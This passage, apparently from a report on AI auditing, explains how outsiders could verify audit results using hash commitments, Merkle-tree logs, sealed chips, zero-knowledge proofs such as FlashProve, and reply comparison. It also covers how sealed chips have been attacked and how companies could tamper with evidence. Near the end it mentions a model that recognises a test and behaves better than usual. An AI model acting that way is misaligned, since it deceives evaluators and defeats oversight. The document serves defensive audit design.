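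Auditors can share a blind spot if they trained at the same companies or rely on funding from the same few foundations, which may favour research on some dangers over others. They may also use the same AI model to read logs too long for any person. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies, so switching to another company's model may not help much.

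An examiner could measure this overlap by giving two auditors the same 50 planted faults. If each misses 15 and their errors are unrelated, four or five faults should get past both. If 11 get past both, the second auditor adds much less than its own detection rate suggests.

That test wouldn't reveal errors that come from the audited company. Two auditors with different staff, methods and funders may still get the same files from the company, and if someone there has edited a log, both will read the edited version.

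## Technical proofs that outsiders can check without seeing the model

An edited log misleads every auditor who reads it, because an ordinary file carries no trace of the change. Cryptography can expose such edits, and it can also let readers check parts of an audit without trusting the auditor. Suppose an auditor reports that a company's new model gave dangerous help in 12 of 1,000 test conversations. A sceptical reader would want proof of four things:

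- the auditor tested the model that customers use;
- the auditor ran the test that the report describes;
- the score is right;
- nobody changed the records or left any out.

### Fingerprints of files and logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The most common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights, called a hash commitment, and keep the weights secret. If it later shows an inspector a file, the inspector can hash the file and check whether the result matches the published hash.

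Short or predictable files need an extra step. If an auditor committed to the sentence "the model will fail 12 questions", anyone could replace the 12 with every number from 0 to 1,000, hash each version, and find the match. To prevent this, the auditor adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and reveals the number along with the file.

A single hash is awkward for a log with a million entries, because a reader would need the whole log to check one entry. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle solved this in 1979 with a tree of hashes:

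1. The company hashes each entry separately.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half a million.
3. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. A million entries take 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.
4. It publishes the root.

To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the company hands over the entry and 20 other hashes (only 640 bytes in total), one for each round. The reader hashes the entry, joins the result to the first of the 20, hashes again, and repeats this with the rest. If the final result matches the root, the entry was in the log when the company published the root.

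In the earlier example, a model rewrote a failing test one night. If the company published the log's root the next morning, nobody could later tone down the entry and still match the root. But if someone deleted the entry before the root was published, the remaining log would still match. Publishing a root every few minutes leaves less time to delete entries unnoticed, and numbering the entries exposes gaps left by later deletions. Neither measure reveals an event that the company never logged.

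*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting co-hosted by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes proposals to log a model's inputs and outputs securely and to measure the power that AI chips use. Power readings are coarse, but as a second, independent record they could, like compute accounting, reveal work missing from the log.

Merkle trees could also make redactions easier to check. METR could have hashed each paragraph of its full November assessment of Anthropic and printed the tree's root hash in the public version. If Anthropic gave the British committee what it said was the full report, the committee could check whether it matched METR's original.

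### Running the test inside a sealed chip

Running a test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip, can show that a model got a particular score, which a hash can't do. The chip encrypts the test program's memory so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter it. When the program starts, the chip hashes its code. It then uses a secret key stored on the chip to sign a statement containing this hash and the program's results. Anyone can check the signature using public information from the chip's maker.

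Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of an AI audit that runs inside a sealed program. The company encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts its test so that only the program can open them, and neither side sees the other's. The program runs the test and publishes a signed result tied to the hashes of the model and the test. The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on 500 prompts from each of three public tests.

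The prototype worked, but slowly. Amazon's sealed environment used ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version under somewhat different settings. A genuine signed score can therefore describe a slightly different model from the one customers use. The sealed program can certify that it made the compressed model from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

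Newer GPUs have their own sealed modes, which remove most of the slowdown. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU to produce signed test scores for models of up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Hashing and signing made the tests take 0.1% to 11% longer than on the same sealed machine without those steps. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report that sealing itself slows a well-configured model by only about 1% to 3% on Nvidia's newer B200 chips. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, and they measured speed but did not test security. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current sealed systems typically don't suit the largest frontier models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

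### When the suspect owns the data centre

A signed result is worthless if someone has stolen the chip's signing key. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that can extract secrets from sealed environments. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a device that sits between a computer's memory and its socket. They work because the chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. With keys stolen through TEE.fail, the researchers ran AI programs outside the sealed environment while the machine still certified that they were inside it. SC Media reports that the device needs only cheap, off-the-shelf electronics and that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

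Since these attacks require access to the machine, *TEE Anchor* considers guarded data centres more resistant to them. That should reassure a bank that rents a cloud server, but it is less reassuring in an AI audit, where the audited company has a motive to cheat and may own the data centre and employ the guards. The audit would be safer on machines the company doesn't control, but the company would then have to send its encrypted weights there and trust the machines' owner not to attack the chips.

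Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. But each extra system holds another copy of the weights and the test, and breaking into any one of them could leak both.

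### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can run the model on any hardware. It then produces a file that lets a checker verify the calculation without seeing the weights.

This is possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company says that multiplying *A* by *B* gives *C*, and that each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. The ordinary method takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

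*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes only about 50 million multiplications. The two sides always match if *C* is right, and they almost never match if *C* is wrong anywhere, provided the checker picks the numbers in *r* from a large enough range. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published this check in the 1970s.

Here the checker can see all three matrices. A zero-knowledge proof combines similar random checks with commitments to the hidden numbers and uses random masks to keep the answers from revealing anything else.

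To prove an audit score, a company would publish the score and fingerprints of the weights and the test. The weights would stay hidden, and the questions and answers could too. But in a typical design, the checker has to know the model's architecture, which determines the equations to check. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR. The proof also has to cover the grading, so if a second language model grades the answers, the company has to prove that this model's output was computed correctly too.

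The main obstacle has been the computation needed to produce the proofs. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured this for three sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, an older system, on a larger model. *Sable* (2026) presents a newer system, and the last row of the table gives the result for Anthropic's FlashProve.

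| System | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 104 seconds for 16 tokens |
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 222 seconds for 16 tokens |
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run |
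| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Roughly 15 to 25 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, of which 17 billion work on each token | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens |

The rows are not strictly comparable. DeepProve ran on ordinary processors while the two newest systems ran on GPUs, and Sable does not yet hide the weights. Even so, proving has become much faster. *Sable* reports a proving time per parameter and token 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's, and attributes part of that to a faster GPU.

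*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that trades certainty for speed. The company running the model builds a Merkle tree over the intermediate values of a run, and the checker asks to see some of those values. Committing to the whole run took about 6 milliseconds, but the checker can miss an error in a part it didn't ask to see. The company also has to reveal the weights used in the parts the checker sees.

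Companies could also prove facts about how they trained a model, but that work is at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times of 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Each proof covers a sample of 512 tokens, while companies train large models on trillions. Committing to the weights takes about two more minutes per billion parameters.

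### What FlashProve costs

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026, after building it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It proves that a particular reply came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly answers customers with a different model to save money. Auditors similarly can't tell whether the model they tested is the one customers get.

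The company first publishes a commitment to the weights and then produces a proof for each request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the measured costs for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
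| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with simply running the model | About 72 to 94 times as much |

*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers had produced such a proof for Maverick only once before, which took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds, which is more than 5,000 times faster, though the hardware may have differed.

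Proving everything would still be expensive. The 23 successful runs of AISI's Zero Energy cyber test cost about $7,000 in model usage. Proving them would cost 72 to 94 times as much, or between $500,000 and $660,000. FlashProve also can't do it yet, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), while an AI agent attacking a network may use millions.

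For tests with short answers, the company could prove only a random sample. It would first commit to all its replies, and the checker would then pick 100 of them. If 5% of the replies came from some other model, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

At the measured speed, one GPU could produce the 100 proofs in about 16 minutes, and a reader could check them in about half an hour. The checker has to choose the replies after the company commits, because otherwise the company could use the right model for only those replies.

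The software could also contain mistakes. Claude helped write it, so the team stated the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Pogorelec reports that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might still differ, and that somebody has to compare them by hand. No formal guarantee covers the program that produces the proofs. A mistake in that program is unlikely to let a false proof pass, because the checking program should reject it, but it could leak information about the weights.

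FlashProve is a research prototype. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

### Comparing a model's replies

Outsiders can test whether two models are the same without any proof from the company. They send both models the same prompts many times and measure how much the two sets of replies differ. They then shuffle all the replies into two random piles and measure again, repeating this many times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the models are probably not the same.

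In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested whether a service was running the original model by comparing its replies with that model's. With about ten replies per prompt, their test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time. They then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Compressing a model or changing its settings also alters its replies, so these services may not have been cheating.

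Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model, but an auditor could publish harmless prompts and replies from its audit for anyone to compare with replies from the product on sale. This would probably show if the product used a completely different model, but miss a change that rarely affected replies. If an altered model behaved differently on one prompt in 10,000, a comparison using 500 prompts would have only about a 5% chance of including such a prompt.

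In newer methods, someone with a trusted copy of the model reruns the same prompt with the same random choices and compares the result with the original reply token by token. The two can differ slightly even when the provider is honest, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues allowed for this and could tell a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. This check requires the weights, so it suits an embedded auditor or a regulator better than an ordinary reader.

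### One score, checked from start to finish

These tools can be combined to prove the score of 12 out of 1,000, in a procedure close to the one in *Attestable Audits*:

1. The company hashes the weights and settings of its model and posts the hash to a public log that neither it nor the auditor controls.
2. The auditor hashes its questions, its grading program and a random number, and posts that hash too. The test is now sealed.
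3. A third party starts a sealed machine that runs published software. The chip signs a statement containing the hash of that software and a new encryption key.
4. The company and the auditor check the statement. Each then encrypts its files with the new key and sends them to the machine.
5. The machine hashes the files, puts the 1,000 questions to the model and grades the answers. It also builds a Merkle tree of the transcripts.
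6. The chip signs a result containing the model's hash, the test's hash, the score and the root of the tree. The machine posts this to the public log and erases its memory.

A reader with a laptop can then check the chip's signature, and can build the published software to confirm that its hash matches the one in the chip's statement. The reader can also compare the model and test hashes with those posted at the start. A hash would not match if the company had swapped the model or the auditor had changed a question, and the signature check would fail if somebody had changed the 12 to a 2.

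The company could still commit to an especially safe model at the start and sell a different one. To rule that out, the replies it sends customers must carry proof of which model wrote them, either from a sealed machine or from a system like FlashProve. The company could also run the test ten times and publish only the best score. The auditor would notice, because it has to send the test again for each new key. Readers would notice too if the software posted an entry to the log before every run.

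When the auditor retires the test, it can publish the questions and the random number so anyone can confirm they match the sealed version. Readers could then ask for a few randomly chosen transcripts, each with ten hashes to prove it belongs to the tree, and judge whether the grading was sensible. If the transcripts are too dangerous to publish, a second team could read them in a secure room.

All this depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Anyone who stole the key could sign a score of 2 out of 1,000 without running the test.

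### Which tools are ready

| Tool | Use outside AI audits | Readiness for AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments and Merkle trees | Routine, for example in public logs of website certificates | Ready now |
| Trusted execution environments | Cloud companies sell them | Prototypes with small models |
| Statistical comparison of replies | Researchers have checked commercial services | Ready for models with a public reference copy |
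| Recomputation | Prototypes | Prototypes, for people who have the weights |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Some blockchains use them | Demonstrations |

Companies today can usually show an auditor only a log, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Even that may not exist, because Amazon's Bedrock service, through which businesses use AI models, doesn't record requests unless the customer turns logging on. An AI company could start publishing daily roots of its internal logs with very little effort. The other tools need more work, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues consider the upper levels of their scale, which are meant to resist deception, unfeasible for now.

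### What no proof can cover

A proof shows that a computer did a calculation correctly, but not that the calculation was worth doing. If the auditor's 1,000 questions were too easy, or the model recognised them as a test and behaved better than usual, the score of 12 would be correctly calculated but misleading, and the chip would still sign it. A careless reader might even trust the score more because of the signature.

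These methods mostly can't verify interviews. An auditor can hash a recorded interview with an engineer and later prove that nobody has edited it since, but can't use the hash to tell whether the engineer was honest or well informed, or whether a colleague would have disagreed.

These tools could have covered part of METR's November assessment. Anthropic could have committed to the benchmark results behind its models' scores and then proved that they gave METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up. The proof would take little compute, because the calculation is tiny compared with running a language model. Sceptics could ask for the estimate under their own assumptions about task difficulty, and Anthropic could prove that too without revealing the benchmark results. It would need further proofs to show that unreleased models achieved those results. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of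 the acceleration could not be proved this way, because it was a judgement and not the result of a calculation.
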